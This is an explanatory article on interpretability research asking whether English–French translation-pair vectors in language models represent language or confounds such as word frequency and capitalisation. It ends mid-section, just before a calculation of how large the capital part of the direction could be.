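# What English–French translation pairs measure in a language model: language, spelling, tokens and training data

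## What is an English–French direction, and how is it built from word pairs?

An English–French direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's stored numbers and take to represent the difference between English and French. To build it, they collect English words with their French translations, subtract the model's vector for each English word from its vector for the French one, and average the differences. They hope the average also points from English towards French for words outside the list.

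The recipe applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts people recognise, such as gender, tense or the language of a text, as directions in a space of vectors. The hypothesis appeals to researchers because, if French is a direction, they can detect it in a model with a little arithmetic and produce it by adding a vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

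Translated words can differ in more than language, though. "Maison" is much rarer than "house" in the text that most models learn from, and "April" has a capital letter that "avril" lacks. So the averaged vector may represent French, these other differences, or a mix of both.

### Tokens, vectors and the softmax rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. "House" is one token, while "princess" splits into "prin" and "cess". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) tested most of the definitions that follow on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

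For every token y the model stores an unembedding vector, γ(y), which in LLaMA-2 is a list of 4,096 numbers. When the model has read some text x, its layers turn that text into one more vector of the same length, the context vector λ(x). To score a token as the next word, the model takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The softmax rule then turns scores into probabilities:

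P(y given x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get an actual probability, one divides by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary.

Take a context after which either "house" or "maison" could come. Both probabilities have the same sum underneath, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second, and the logarithm removes the exponentials:

log [P(maison given x) / P(house given x)] = λ(x)·γ(maison) − λ(x)·γ(house) = λ(x)·(γ(maison) − γ(house))

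The two words affect the log-odds only through the difference between their vectors. If "maison" scores 5 and "house" scores 3, the log-odds are 2, and the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write "maison" as "house". Scores of 105 and 103 would give the same odds. Adding the same vector to the vector of every token in the vocabulary would not change any prediction.

This is why researchers work with differences, but it also causes a problem. The softmax rule has no separate term for how common a word is or whether it begins with a capital, so whatever makes the model favour "maison" over "house" in one context and not in another must act through that single difference vector. The vector therefore reflects the rarity of "maison" as well as the fact that it is French.

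The derivation holds only for the model's final vector, the one just before the scoring step. Lee and colleagues point out that papers often use these results to justify claims about a model's middle layers, which the proofs do not cover.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that is influenced by the context and influences the output word. For English–French, W is 0 for English and 1 for French. A counterfactual pair is the two words, Y(0) and Y(1), that would be output under the two values of W, and they should differ only in W. For gender, "man" and "woman" form such a pair, as do "king" and "queen".

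The definition assumes that we can tell the value of W from the word alone. This is easy for "king" but a little harder when W is language, because "table" and "question" are words in both English and French.

If the concept has a linear representation in the strict sense, every pair's difference is a positive multiple of a single vector, written γ̄ with the concept's name as a subscript. The log-odds for any pair are then α times λ(x)·γ̄, where α is a positive number that can differ between pairs. Nobody expects real models to satisfy this exactly, so Park and colleagues look for approximate agreement.

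They also need a way to say that two concepts are independent. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values gives a sensible word. Language and gender pass:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

English–French and English–Russian fail, because one of the four cells would need a word that is French and Russian at once.

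A table with language as its rows and capitalisation as its columns is useful for checking a translation pair. For the month of April, the cells hold "April", "april", "Avril" and "avril". All four strings exist (French writes "Avril" at the start of a sentence), so language and capitalisation can vary independently. A clean pair for language would change only the language, from "April" to "Avril" or from "april" to "avril". The dictionary pair, "April" and "avril", changes both. Park and colleagues print this pair as the example for their English–French list.

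### The average, and how to measure angles

To estimate the direction, Park and colleagues take the mean over all n pairs on the list:

γ̃ = (1/n) × Σ [γ(French word) − γ(English word)]

They then divide by the length of γ̃ so that the result has length one. Their English–French list has 46 pairs supplied by ChatGPT-4, and the researchers kept a pair only if each word was a single token. *Concept Component Analysis*, a later paper that reuses all 27 of their concepts, calls the pairs clean and expert-curated, which seems generous for the language lists. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to 28 contrasts between European languages in three newer models. They more cautiously describe translations as "approximate counterfactual pairs", a practical stand-in for a real intervention on language.

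"Length" and "angle" need a definition here because training does not determine one. If we replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ and every context vector λ by the inverse transpose of A times λ, for any invertible matrix A, all the dot products between the two stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the angles between unembedding vectors can change considerably. Any reported cosine (the usual measure of angle, 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones) therefore depends on a choice of geometry, even if that choice is not stated. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference between two vectors keeps its role under any such change of coordinates, while only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines.

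Park and colleagues choose theirs by a principle. Causally separable concepts should be perpendicular, and they call any inner product with that property a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept tells little about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, say, should not help much in guessing whether it refers to a man. Given that, and enough separable concepts to span the space, they arrive at

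⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ M v, with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary (a vocabulary that in LLaMA-2 is mostly English). In effect this measures every direction in units of how much the vocabulary varies along it. A gap of a given size counts for less where words are widely spread out and for more where they sit close together.

Requiring perpendicularity does not fully determine the formula. It leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, 4,096 in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting these parameters, and they use the simplest option. Lee and colleagues add that right angles are weak evidence that concepts are separable, because random vectors in a space this large are already close to perpendicular, and adjusting for covariance can produce near-right angles between concepts that are not separable.

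The causal inner product appears in the averaging formula only as the divisor. It changes the average's measured length and its angle with other vectors, but the average is still the same mixture of whatever the word pairs had in common.

### The difference as a sum

One can write that mixture out. For each pair,

γ(French word) − γ(English word) = language + capitals + frequency + tokenization + meaning residue

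The language part is whatever the model stores about French itself. The capitals part is present in pairs such as "April" and "avril", where only the English word is capitalized, and absent in pairs such as "house" and "maison". The frequency part comes from one word being rarer than the other in the training text. For a model trained mainly on English, the rarer word is nearly always the French one. Tokenization also contributes, even among single-token words. The French word "est" shares its token with the opening of "estuary" and "estrange", so one vector has to represent both uses. The meaning residue is any difference in meaning between the word and its translation. This breakdown assumes that the parts add up, an assumption shared by anyone who looks for concept directions.

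Averaging tends to cancel any part that points one way for some pairs and the opposite way for others. If the meaning residues are independent and have a mean of zero, their average over 46 pairs is about 1/√46, or 15%, of the size of a typical one. A part with the same sign in every pair does not shrink, so even ten thousand pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the same blend.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the model's space had only three axes, for language, capital letters and frequency, all at right angles, and suppose three pairs had these differences:

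| Pair (invented numbers) | Language | Capital | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| April → avril | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| house → maison | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| friend → ami | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean | 1 | −0.33 | −2 |

The mean has length √(1 + 0.11 + 4), about 2.26, so its cosine with the language axis is 1/2.26 = 0.44. Its cosine with the frequency axis is −0.88, so a vector computed this way and labelled "English to French" would mostly mean "common to rare". Averaging shrinks the capital part to a third of its size because only one pair has it. The capital part doesn't cancel, because no pair on the list goes from a small letter to a capital.

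The three pairs also agree closely with one another. Their cosines with the mean are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99. Agreement between pairs shows that they share something, which in this example is mainly frequency.

The choice of inner product changes the cosine between the mean vector (1, −0.33, −2) and the language axis, but it doesn't change the vector itself. Suppose the words in the vocabulary have a variance of 4 along the frequency axis and 1 along each of the other two. Under the causal inner product, the cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.69.

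Park and colleagues argue that their direction avoids this sort of contamination, unlike a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to tell French contexts from English ones. If French text happened to be mostly about men, a probe could use maleness as a sign of French. A direction built from counterfactual pairs would not, because each pair holds gender fixed. This argument is sound for a property that is correlated with French in running text but held fixed within the pairs. It doesn't apply to a property that changes within the pairs, as frequency does in nearly all of them. The conclusion that the direction contains only language restates the definition of a counterfactual pair, in which the two words differ only in language.

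Researchers who build directions for other purposes have run into the same problem. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the direction along which models decline to answer, and warns that any leftover difference between the two sides of a comparison can end up in the direction. Its remedy was to write both sides from one template and change a single slot. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where the prompts for an age direction paired young women with old men and the resulting vector changed people's sex along with their age.

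Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a confound. They built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, then subtracted the average vector over all concepts from the average for a target concept. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. When they added it to the model's internal state to bring out the concept, the score fell from 0.565 without the confound to 0.306 with it. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583. The vectors were averages over whole prompts from inside a model, so the figures do not carry over to word pairs, but the mechanism is the same as in the three-pair example. The recovery is encouraging because it shows that a known confound can be removed if one has a direction for it.

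The other remedy is to choose better pairs. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds 23 concepts to the original 27, each with 50 pairs controlled for word class, word structure and frequency. Translation pairs would be hard to control this way, because matching "maison" for frequency in a mainly English training set would require an English word that means the same as "house" but is much rarer.

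### When one pair fits several concepts

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, raise a more basic objection to the pairs, which is that without context, a pair of tokens does not determine which concept it is an example of. "King" and "queen" may stand for male and female, for words starting with k and words starting with q, or for a playing card and the one ranked just below it.

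A direction taken from a single word pair can't be identified as the English–French direction. One pair gives only one difference, which could equally represent any concept that the pair exemplifies.

Averaging over a list of pairs partly answers the objection. "Man" and "woman", or "actor" and "actress", do not go from k to q and are not playing cards, so those accidental concepts shrink in the average, as the meaning residue does.

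The concepts that remain are the ones that fit the whole list of word pairs. Park and colleagues treat word frequency as a separate concept, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". For a model trained mainly on English, the frequency list could also include "house" and "maison", along with most of the other translation pairs.

Nguyen and Leng's own method replaces token pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts, scales each pair's difference to length one, and adds up the scaled differences. The prompts supply the missing context, and the scaling stops a few long differences from dominating the sum. Neither step removes a difference that every pair shares. With scaling, the direction built from the three invented pairs above still has a cosine of 0.44 with the language axis.

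### Three readings of the direction

Suppose the averaged vector does point from English to French reliably. There are still at least three views of what it represents.

On the separate-variable reading, the model has a component for language that is distinct from spelling, frequency and other properties, and the average contains this component plus some contamination. Marinov and colleagues describe such a component as a variable that one could monitor and change independently. If this reading is right, a clean component should remain as the controls improve. With pairs matched for capitals and frequency, the invented mean would become (1, 0, 0), and adding that vector to a context would make French words more likely without making rare words more likely.

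Marinov and colleagues contrast the first possibility with the correlated-bundle reading, in which there is no separate language component and language identity may emerge from entangled features that come from shared training data, scripts and history. The 1 in the language column would then stand for properties that nobody has listed yet, such as accents, word endings and typical neighbouring words. As researchers list and match these properties, the value in that column should shrink towards zero. Word lists that differ in these properties should also give noticeably different directions.

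On the constitutive reading, too, there is only a bundle, but this is no disappointment because a language is a bundle of that kind. *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2025) traces to Leonard Bloomfield and W. V. Quine the similar view that a word is a set of utterances and a language is a set of such sets. Dialect maps also lend the constitutive reading some support, because the lines that mark where one pronunciation or word gives way to another rarely coincide completely.

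The literature on discrimination makes this argument most clearly. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) uses the example of being Catholic. If believing in papal infallibility and going to Sunday Mass are part of what makes someone Catholic, it is unclear what it would mean to change whether someone is Catholic while holding those two things fixed. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) distinguishes two replies to such arguments. One is to study a single cue at a time and set aside the effect of the whole category. The other is to keep the category whole and deny that an all-else-equal comparison can measure its effect. For French, the first reply would mean measuring accents, capitals and endings separately, and the second would mean giving up on a pure language direction.

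On the constitutive reading, the capitalization part of the difference between "April" and "avril" belongs in the direction, because writing months in lowercase is a rule of French. The frequency part still doesn't belong, because it depends on LLaMA-2's training data rather than on French. A model trained mostly on French text should have the frequency part reversed, even though the language is the same. If capitalization counts as French and frequency as contamination, the ideal vector in the invented example is (1, −0.33, 0). The actual mean has a cosine of 0.47 with it, only slightly higher than 0.44.

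If experiments match English and French on one property after another and no difference remains, that is evidence against the separate-variable reading. It is harder to test the other two readings against each other, because they predict much the same vectors and differ on which properties make a text French.

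## What have word-pair experiments found about the English–French direction?

The vector differences between English words and their French translations tend to point the same way. Park and colleagues found this in LLaMA-2, and later work found it in three newer models, along with a related direction in whole translated sentences. These results are good evidence that the word pairs have something in common that the models store consistently, but weaker evidence that it is language, because most of the tests would give the same result if the direction largely reflected word frequency or spelling.

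### Agreement among the pairs

Park and colleagues computed directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90% English. Most came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word relations such as singular and plural or country and capital. The rest were word frequency and four language contrasts: English–French (46 pairs), French–German (35), French–Spanish (35) and German–Spanish (22). Only the plural and past-tense lists were longer than the English–French list.

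The researchers used leave-one-out projections to test whether the 46 differences point in a similar direction. For each pair, they computed the direction from the other 45 and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extends along it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 pairs of randomly chosen words. These projections centre on zero because the two words in a random pair are equally likely to come in either order. The true pairs had clearly larger projections for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, as in "bus" and "seats".

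Setting the pair aside matters because including it would shift the average towards it. Even if the 46 differences were equally long and all perpendicular to one another, and so had nothing in common, each would have a cosine of 1/√46, or about 0.15, with their average. With the pair left out, the cosine would be zero. Averaging therefore doesn't explain the agreement that Park and colleagues found.

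A leave-one-out projection can't expose a confound that the missing pair shares with the rest, though. The three invented pairs from the previous section show this. With "April" and "avril" set aside, the other two pairs both have the difference (1, 0, −2), for language, capitals and frequency. The April difference is (1, −1, −2), and with the ordinary inner product its projection is

(1×1 + (−1)×0 + (−2)×(−2)) / √5 = 5/√5 = 2.24

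Four-fifths of this projection comes from frequency. If we set the language column to zero in all three pairs, so that the imaginary model stores nothing about French, the projection only falls to 2, and Park and colleagues would still have seen a good result.

### What the random pairs leave open

There is a further oddity in the averaging formula, which is that it ignores who is paired with whom. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

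(1/n) × Σ [γ(French word) − γ(English word)] = (average French vector) − (average English vector)

The direction runs from the average of one group of words to the average of the other, so pairing "house" with "avril" and "April" with "maison" would give exactly the same direction. Translation affects which words get onto the two lists and keeps the lists balanced in meaning, but how the words are then paired has no effect on the result.

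This means that pairs can agree merely because their first words are in one region of the space and their second words are in another. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how much agreement arises this way. They used word2vec, an older system that gives each word a single vector, and the same analogy collection that Park and colleagues later drew on. For each relation, they computed the average cosine between the pairs' differences, first with the correct pairs and then with the second words shuffled or replaced by random words.

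| Pairs | Grammatical endings | Facts, such as capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.295 | 0.198 |
| Second words shuffled | 0.111 | 0.170 |
| Second words random | 0.063 | 0.137 |

For facts such as capitals, most of the agreement remained when the pairs were shuffled, so that France went with Beijing and China with Paris. There was some agreement even when only one word of each pair came from a coherent list. It disappeared only when both words of every pair were random. Park and colleagues used random pairs of this kind as their baseline, which is the easiest one to beat.

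Fournier and colleagues recommend comparing correct pairs with shuffled ones instead. That would be a good test of whether a model stores translation as a regular step from one word to its equivalent. It would be an odd test of language, because a shuffled pair such as "house" and "avril" still goes from English to French. All the words in the second list are French, so a test of language should hope to find roughly a difference between the region of the English words and the region of the French words. But the French words are also rarer as a group, so that difference could reflect rarity rather than language.

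A more useful baseline would keep the suspected confound, word frequency, without the change of language. It could pair common English words with rarer English words, matching the difference in frequency between "house" and "maison". If those pairs projected as far along the English–French direction as the translation pairs do, the direction would mostly reflect frequency, whereas projections near zero would mean that frequency is a minor part of it.

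### Overlap with other directions

Park and colleagues also measured the angles between all 27 directions. Under the causal inner product, most were nearly perpendicular to one another. The English–French direction overlapped with French–German and French–Spanish but was nearly perpendicular to German–Spanish.

It would be natural to conclude that the model has a component for French, which turns up in every contrast that involves French. But the same pattern appears whenever the languages are merely distinct. Let e, f, g and s be the average vectors for English, French, German and Spanish words, and assume that all four are perpendicular and have length one. Then

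(f − e)·(g − f) = f·g − f·f − e·g + e·f = −1

Each of the two differences has length √2, so their cosine is −1/2. The other cases work the same way:

| Two contrasts | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| English→French and English→German | 1/2 |
| English→French and French→German | −1/2 |
| English→French and German→Spanish | 0 |

The heatmap shows absolute values, so 1/2 and −1/2 get the same colour. Any three points equally distant from each other form an equilateral triangle, whose successive sides have a cosine of −1/2, even if the vectors are not perpendicular.

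The English–French and French–German contrasts overlap because both contain the French average. The overlap doesn't show what makes that average distinctive, which could be grammar, accents or the kind of website the French text came from. A cosine far from −1/2 would be more interesting, because it would give a rough idea of how far French stands apart from English and German. The cosine would be −0.8 if the French vector were twice as long as the other two, and −0.2 if it were half as long.

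The heatmaps suggest a possible confound. Under the ordinary inner product, the English–French direction had only low overlap with the other language directions. Its overlap with the two French contrasts appeared only under the causal inner product. The word-frequency direction, by contrast, overlapped with many supposedly independent concepts under the ordinary inner product and much less under the causal one.

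A frequency component in the English–French direction would explain its low overlap under the ordinary inner product. Suppose the French-minus-English difference has an extra −2 on a frequency axis, as in the invented pairs, and the French–German difference has nothing there because both languages are rare in the training text. The ordinary cosine between the two differences then shrinks from −0.5 to −0.29. If the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the frequency axis and 1 along the others, the causal inner product brings the cosine back to −0.41. Other properties that vary widely over the vocabulary could produce the same effect, so this only hints at a frequency component.

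The overlaps near zero are best compared with those between random directions. If one of two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space is used as an axis, the cosine between them is the other's coordinate along that axis. The squares of a unit vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to one, so the average square is 1/4,096 and a typical coordinate is 1/64, or about 0.016. Around 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, which would look like zero on a colour scale that runs up to one.

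Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raise this objection to the whole approach. Like Lee and colleagues, they argue that the causal inner product worsens the problem by pushing word vectors towards right angles. The vectors could become exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as words, but LLaMA-2 has about eight words for every dimension, so the effect is only partial. Golechha and colleagues also used the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group to test word categories that should show no special structure. The vectors for joy were nearly perpendicular to those for sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each gave similar right angles, and so did a model with random, untrained word vectors.

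So the near-right angle between the English–French and German–Spanish directions proves little. A language shared by both pairs can explain an overlap close to 1/2, which is about thirty times the typical random value and therefore too large to be chance.

### From word lists to running text

Park and colleagues tested whether a direction made from stored word vectors is connected to how the model handles French text. They took passages from Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each passage's context vector with the concept directions. For English and French, they used 209 English passages and 231 French ones, each ending just before a chosen word such as "house" or "maison".

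The researchers took these test words from word2word, an automatically built bilingual lexicon, not from the ChatGPT-4 list used to derive the direction. They kept only single-token pairs where each word was the other's top translation.

They discuss only the French–Spanish case at length. The French–Spanish direction separated the passages by language, with French ones below zero and Spanish ones above, while the male–female direction did not. They ran the same test on the English and French passages with all 27 directions and describe the results as analogous.

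It helps to work out what the dot product measures. By the softmax rule, for the average before rescaling,

λ(x)·γ̃ = (1/46) × Σ log [P(French word given x) / P(English word given x)]

This quantity is the average log-odds of the 46 French words against their English translations. A model that can write French should give "maison" higher odds against "house" after a French passage than after an English one. A model that failed this test would hardly be able to continue a French sentence. The result does connect the direction to the model's behaviour, since the model uses the stored vectors to make its predictions. But any list of French words would pass the test, whatever else those words had in common.

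A frequency component would not remove the separation either. For example, an English passage might have the invented context vector (−1, 0, 1) and a French one (1, 0, 1), where the last number is a preference for common words. Along a pure language axis they score −1 and 1. Along the contaminated mean from the previous section, (1, −0.33, −2), they score −3 and −1. Frequency lowers both scores but leaves the gap at 2, so its effect would show in where the two groups fall relative to zero. The clean split around zero for French and Spanish is reassuring on this point, although one would expect little difference in frequency for those two languages anyway.

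In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) took translated sentences from OPUS Books, a collection of literary texts in several languages, such as "I hesitated for a moment." and "J'hésitai une seconde." For each of the four language contrasts, they sampled 150 sentence pairs, dropped very short and very long ones, and averaged the differences between the context vectors in LLaMA-2 to get a sentence direction. They then compared this direction with each of the 27 word-pair directions.

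The sentence direction for a language contrast aligned relatively strongly with the word direction for the same contrast. It aligned almost as strongly with the word directions for other language contrasts, but only weakly with those for unrelated concepts. The cosines were modest, far below the roughly 0.97 or more that Jiang and colleagues got in simulations with a few artificial concepts. They attributed the lower values to the complexity of natural language and to the possibility that abstract concepts take up more than one dimension.

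This test is better than the Wikipedia one because the paired sentences have roughly the same content and the comparison covers 27 candidate directions, including one for word frequency. If the English–French sentence direction mostly reflected frequency, it should have aligned with the frequency direction, and the generally low scores for unrelated concepts are some evidence that it didn't. However, the frequency list consists of English synonyms, and the model may not represent the rarity of a French word in an English-heavy corpus the same way as the rarity of an English word. Both directions also still include spelling and typical French endings, because French sentences lead to French words.

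Jiang and colleagues also offer a theory of why such directions exist. In their mathematical model, each word corresponds to a unique combination of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and training by gradient descent (small repeated adjustments that reduce prediction error) makes the differences for one concept parallel. The theory assumes pairs that differ in a single concept, so it can't establish that translation pairs do. In the theory, when training covers too few combinations of contexts, the direction for one concept depends on the value of another. This might well happen in a language model that seldom has to predict French words without the usual French spelling and subject matter.

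### Twenty-eight language contrasts

Marinov and colleagues ran the broadest study of this type. They computed a direction for each of the 28 possible pairs among eight languages, four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They added three concepts unrelated to language, including male and female, and repeated the work in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Word pairs for English, French, German and Spanish came from word2word, and those for the other four languages came from Google Translate. As before, both words had to be single tokens.

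Marinov and colleagues used the same leave-one-out projections and random word pairs as Park and colleagues. In Qwen3-4B, the model they discuss in most detail, male–female pairs separated cleanly from random ones, and most language contrasts separated partially. English–French and German–English pairs aligned clearly, while Dutch–Swedish pairs aligned less well but still better than random ones. They attribute weak cases to languages that are closely related or scarce in the model's training data.

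The frequency confound would produce much the same ranking. Both of the clear examples pair English with a language that is rarer in the training data, so their word pairs share a large frequency difference that would add to the alignment. Dutch and Swedish are both relatively rare, so frequency would add little to their alignment. Their alignment could be weak for this reason or because the languages are similar, and the ranking alone can't distinguish the two. Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since French–Spanish pairs also aligned in LLaMA-2 without any English on the list.

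Marinov and colleagues argue that consistency across many contrasts and several models makes it unlikely that quirks of particular words produced the results. This is reasonable for quirks that affect one list or one model, but less convincing for a confound that all of them share, such as the predominance of English. The 28 contrasts are also not fully independent. If each language had one average vector, there would be only eight vectors, and seven contrasts linking them all would determine the other 21. English–German, for instance, would be the sum of English–French and French–German. This holds only approximately because the real word lists differ between contrasts.

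The heatmap resembled the earlier one. Contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues accept that this can happen by default, but they argue that the pattern of deviations is informative. Random noise would scatter the larger overlaps anywhere, whereas the ones they found followed known relationships between languages.

The reply counters the objection that everything in the heatmap is noise. To see how much it adds, we need to exclude the deviations that come from shared languages. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs. In 168 of these, the two contrasts share a language, so eight equally distant points would already give an overlap of 1/2. In the other 210, equally distant points would give an overlap of zero, so a deviation gives some information about how languages resemble each other.

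Italian–Portuguese is a good example. Marinov and colleagues found that this direction partly separates French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, although it involves neither language. With i, p, f and s for the four average word vectors, the overlap between the two contrasts is

(p − i)·(s − f) = (p·s + i·f) − (p·f + i·s)

The overlap is positive when Portuguese resembles Spanish and Italian resembles French more than the other way round. This is what one would expect of Portuguese and Spanish, at least. But the dot products don't show where a resemblance comes from. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, and since it is the same string, the model may well use the same vector for all three. Shared words like this could make related languages look similar even in a model with no separate component for any language. Marinov and colleagues say that some of the overlap may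 come from surface features, such as the capital letters of German nouns.

### Language families as simplices

Marinov and colleagues also report that the languages within a family form a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron in which every corner is joined to every other. The four Germanic languages sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together. The tetrahedron is roughly perpendicular to a direction for Germanic as a whole. They found this arrangement in all three models and interpret it as a hierarchy in which the model encodes the family separately from the individual language.

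The idea comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up paper that Golechha and colleagues criticised. The paper extended the earlier framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. If a model stores "bird" as "animal" plus a refinement, then moving from "bird" to "fish" should not change the animal part, so the step should be perpendicular to the animal direction. Likewise, the step from English to German should be perpendicular to the Germanic direction.

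The shape is almost impossible to avoid, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and four points hardly ever lie in one plane in a space with thousands of dimensions. Golechha and colleagues found simplices even for their nonsense categories and for untrained word vectors.

The right angle to the family direction is nearly as cheap. If the four language vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the Germanic direction is their sum, then

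(English − German)·(English + German + Dutch + Swedish) = |English|² − |German|² = 0

The same calculation would work for a "family" of English, Portuguese and two languages chosen at random. The distances between the corners are more informative than the shape, because random points would be about equally far apart. If Dutch is consistently closer to German than Swedish is, that difference needs an explanation.

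In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) propose an explanation for how language models represent hierarchies that requires no special mechanism. They used English nouns from WordNet, a database that records relations such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Nouns close together in this tree appear near each other in text more often. From that assumption, they proved that word vectors built from co-occurrence counts separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec and also found it in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

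Nava and Wyart's mechanism should apply to languages at least in part, though they did not study them. French words appear mostly near other French words, so co-occurrence alone would gather them into one region. A Germanic branch would form only if German words also appeared near Dutch words more often than near French ones. That is less obvious, though words spelled the same in German and Dutch might help.

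Their theory also suggests a stricter test than looking for a tetrahedron. Across all eight languages, the direction of greatest variation between the language averages should separate Germanic from Romance, and directions with less variation should separate languages within each family. Random points would show no such order. Finding this order would be evidence of structure in the training text, but it would not show whether the model has a component for language apart from the words and spellings that tend to occur together.

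Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that all eight languages in their study belong to two branches of Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, and that tokens with more than one use, such as "est", add noise that the single-token rule can't remove. They suggest that texts with the same content in every language would give a more controlled comparison than word lists. They also found that adding a language direction inside the model shifted the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the text it wrote.

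## Which spelling and capitalisation differences enter the English–French direction?

Differences in capitals and accents can both enter the English–French direction, because the two words of a translation pair can differ in both. Capitals almost certainly do, since the direction overlaps with a separate direction for capitalisation, and "April" loses its capital in "avril", the only English–French pair that Park and colleagues print from their list of 46. How much capitals contribute depends on how many of the pairs lose a capital in French, which is unknown. The contribution of accents is harder to judge, because Park and colleagues had no accent direction to compare with.

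### Single words and running text

English and French share an alphabet, so their writing differs by convention. Some conventions affect single words, and others appear only in a phrase or sentence.

| Convention | English | French | In single-word pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals on months, days and languages | April, Friday, French | avril, vendredi, français | Yes |
| Accents and cedillas | February, already | février, déjà | Yes |
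| Apostrophe for a dropped vowel | the summer | l'été | Hardly ever |
| Space before a question mark | Why? | Pourquoi ? | No |

A vocabulary list on the language-learning site Conjuguemos capitalises all twelve months and seven days in English and none of them in French. Three of the months also have an accent in French ("février", "août" and "décembre"), so a pair such as "February" and "février" differs in language, capitalisation and accents.

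Accented words can pass the single-token filter. Park and colleagues' printed examples for other language contrasts include "année" and "déjà", both single tokens in LLaMA-2. "L'automne" takes more than one token, so the filter removes it.

Apostrophes may still affect the vectors of single words. To predict "été" after "l'", a model needs a vector for "été" that has a high dot product with the context vectors at that position. The vector for "summer" doesn't have to meet this requirement, so the difference between the two vectors could contain information about apostrophes, although neither word has one. This effect should be weaker than the one for capitals, since it is limited to French words that begin with a vowel or a silent h.

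### The overlap with capitalisation

Park and colleagues built their lower-to-upper-case direction from 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always". Under the causal inner product, this direction overlapped noticeably with the English–French, French–German and German–Spanish directions, but not with the French–Spanish one. They suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

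The printed examples fit this explanation. Translating "ami" as "Freund" adds a capital, translating "Arbeit" as "trabajo" removes one, and "année" and "año" are both lower case. Park and colleagues illustrate the rules by saying that German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns. This accounts for German but not quite for English, since French and Spanish also capitalise names like "Paris". English differs from them in capitalising words like "April", "Friday" and "French".

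If the explanation is right, the English–French and German–Spanish directions should point away from capitals, and the French–German direction should point towards them. The published heatmap can't confirm this because it shows only absolute values. Finding the predicted signs for all three overlaps would be stronger evidence than the overlaps alone.

Language and capitalisation are causally separable, as the four English and French forms of "April" showed, so a causal inner product should make their directions perpendicular. If the directions overlap, either the inner product isn't quite causal or the word pairs don't isolate language. If spelling rules explain the overlap, the word pairs don't isolate language, which is awkward for the framework.

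Marinov and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, where the contrasts involving German were associated with capitalisation. They attribute this to the capital letters on German nouns and on English days and months. Their 28 contrasts would allow a finer test than the four in LLaMA-2. The seven that include German should overlap most with capitalisation, the six that pair English with a language other than German should overlap less, and the 15 that include neither should hardly overlap. They single out German, which agrees with the first part of this ranking.

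A language model receives tokens rather than letters. Nothing in the input marks "Always" as a capitalised form of "always", so the lower-to-upper direction has to come from where the two tokens occur. "Always" occurs mainly at the start of a sentence or in a title, whereas "April" is capitalised everywhere. The step from "April" to "avril" may therefore contain only part of the step from "Always" to "always", and the overlap with the lower-to-upper direction could understate how much the capitals contribute.

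### How large the capital part could be

Suppose k of the 46 pairs drop a capital and none gains one. The mean then contains k/46 of a full capital-to-lowercase difference. If we also assume that this difference is as long as the language part and perpendicular to it, we can work out how far capitals turn the direction away from pure language:

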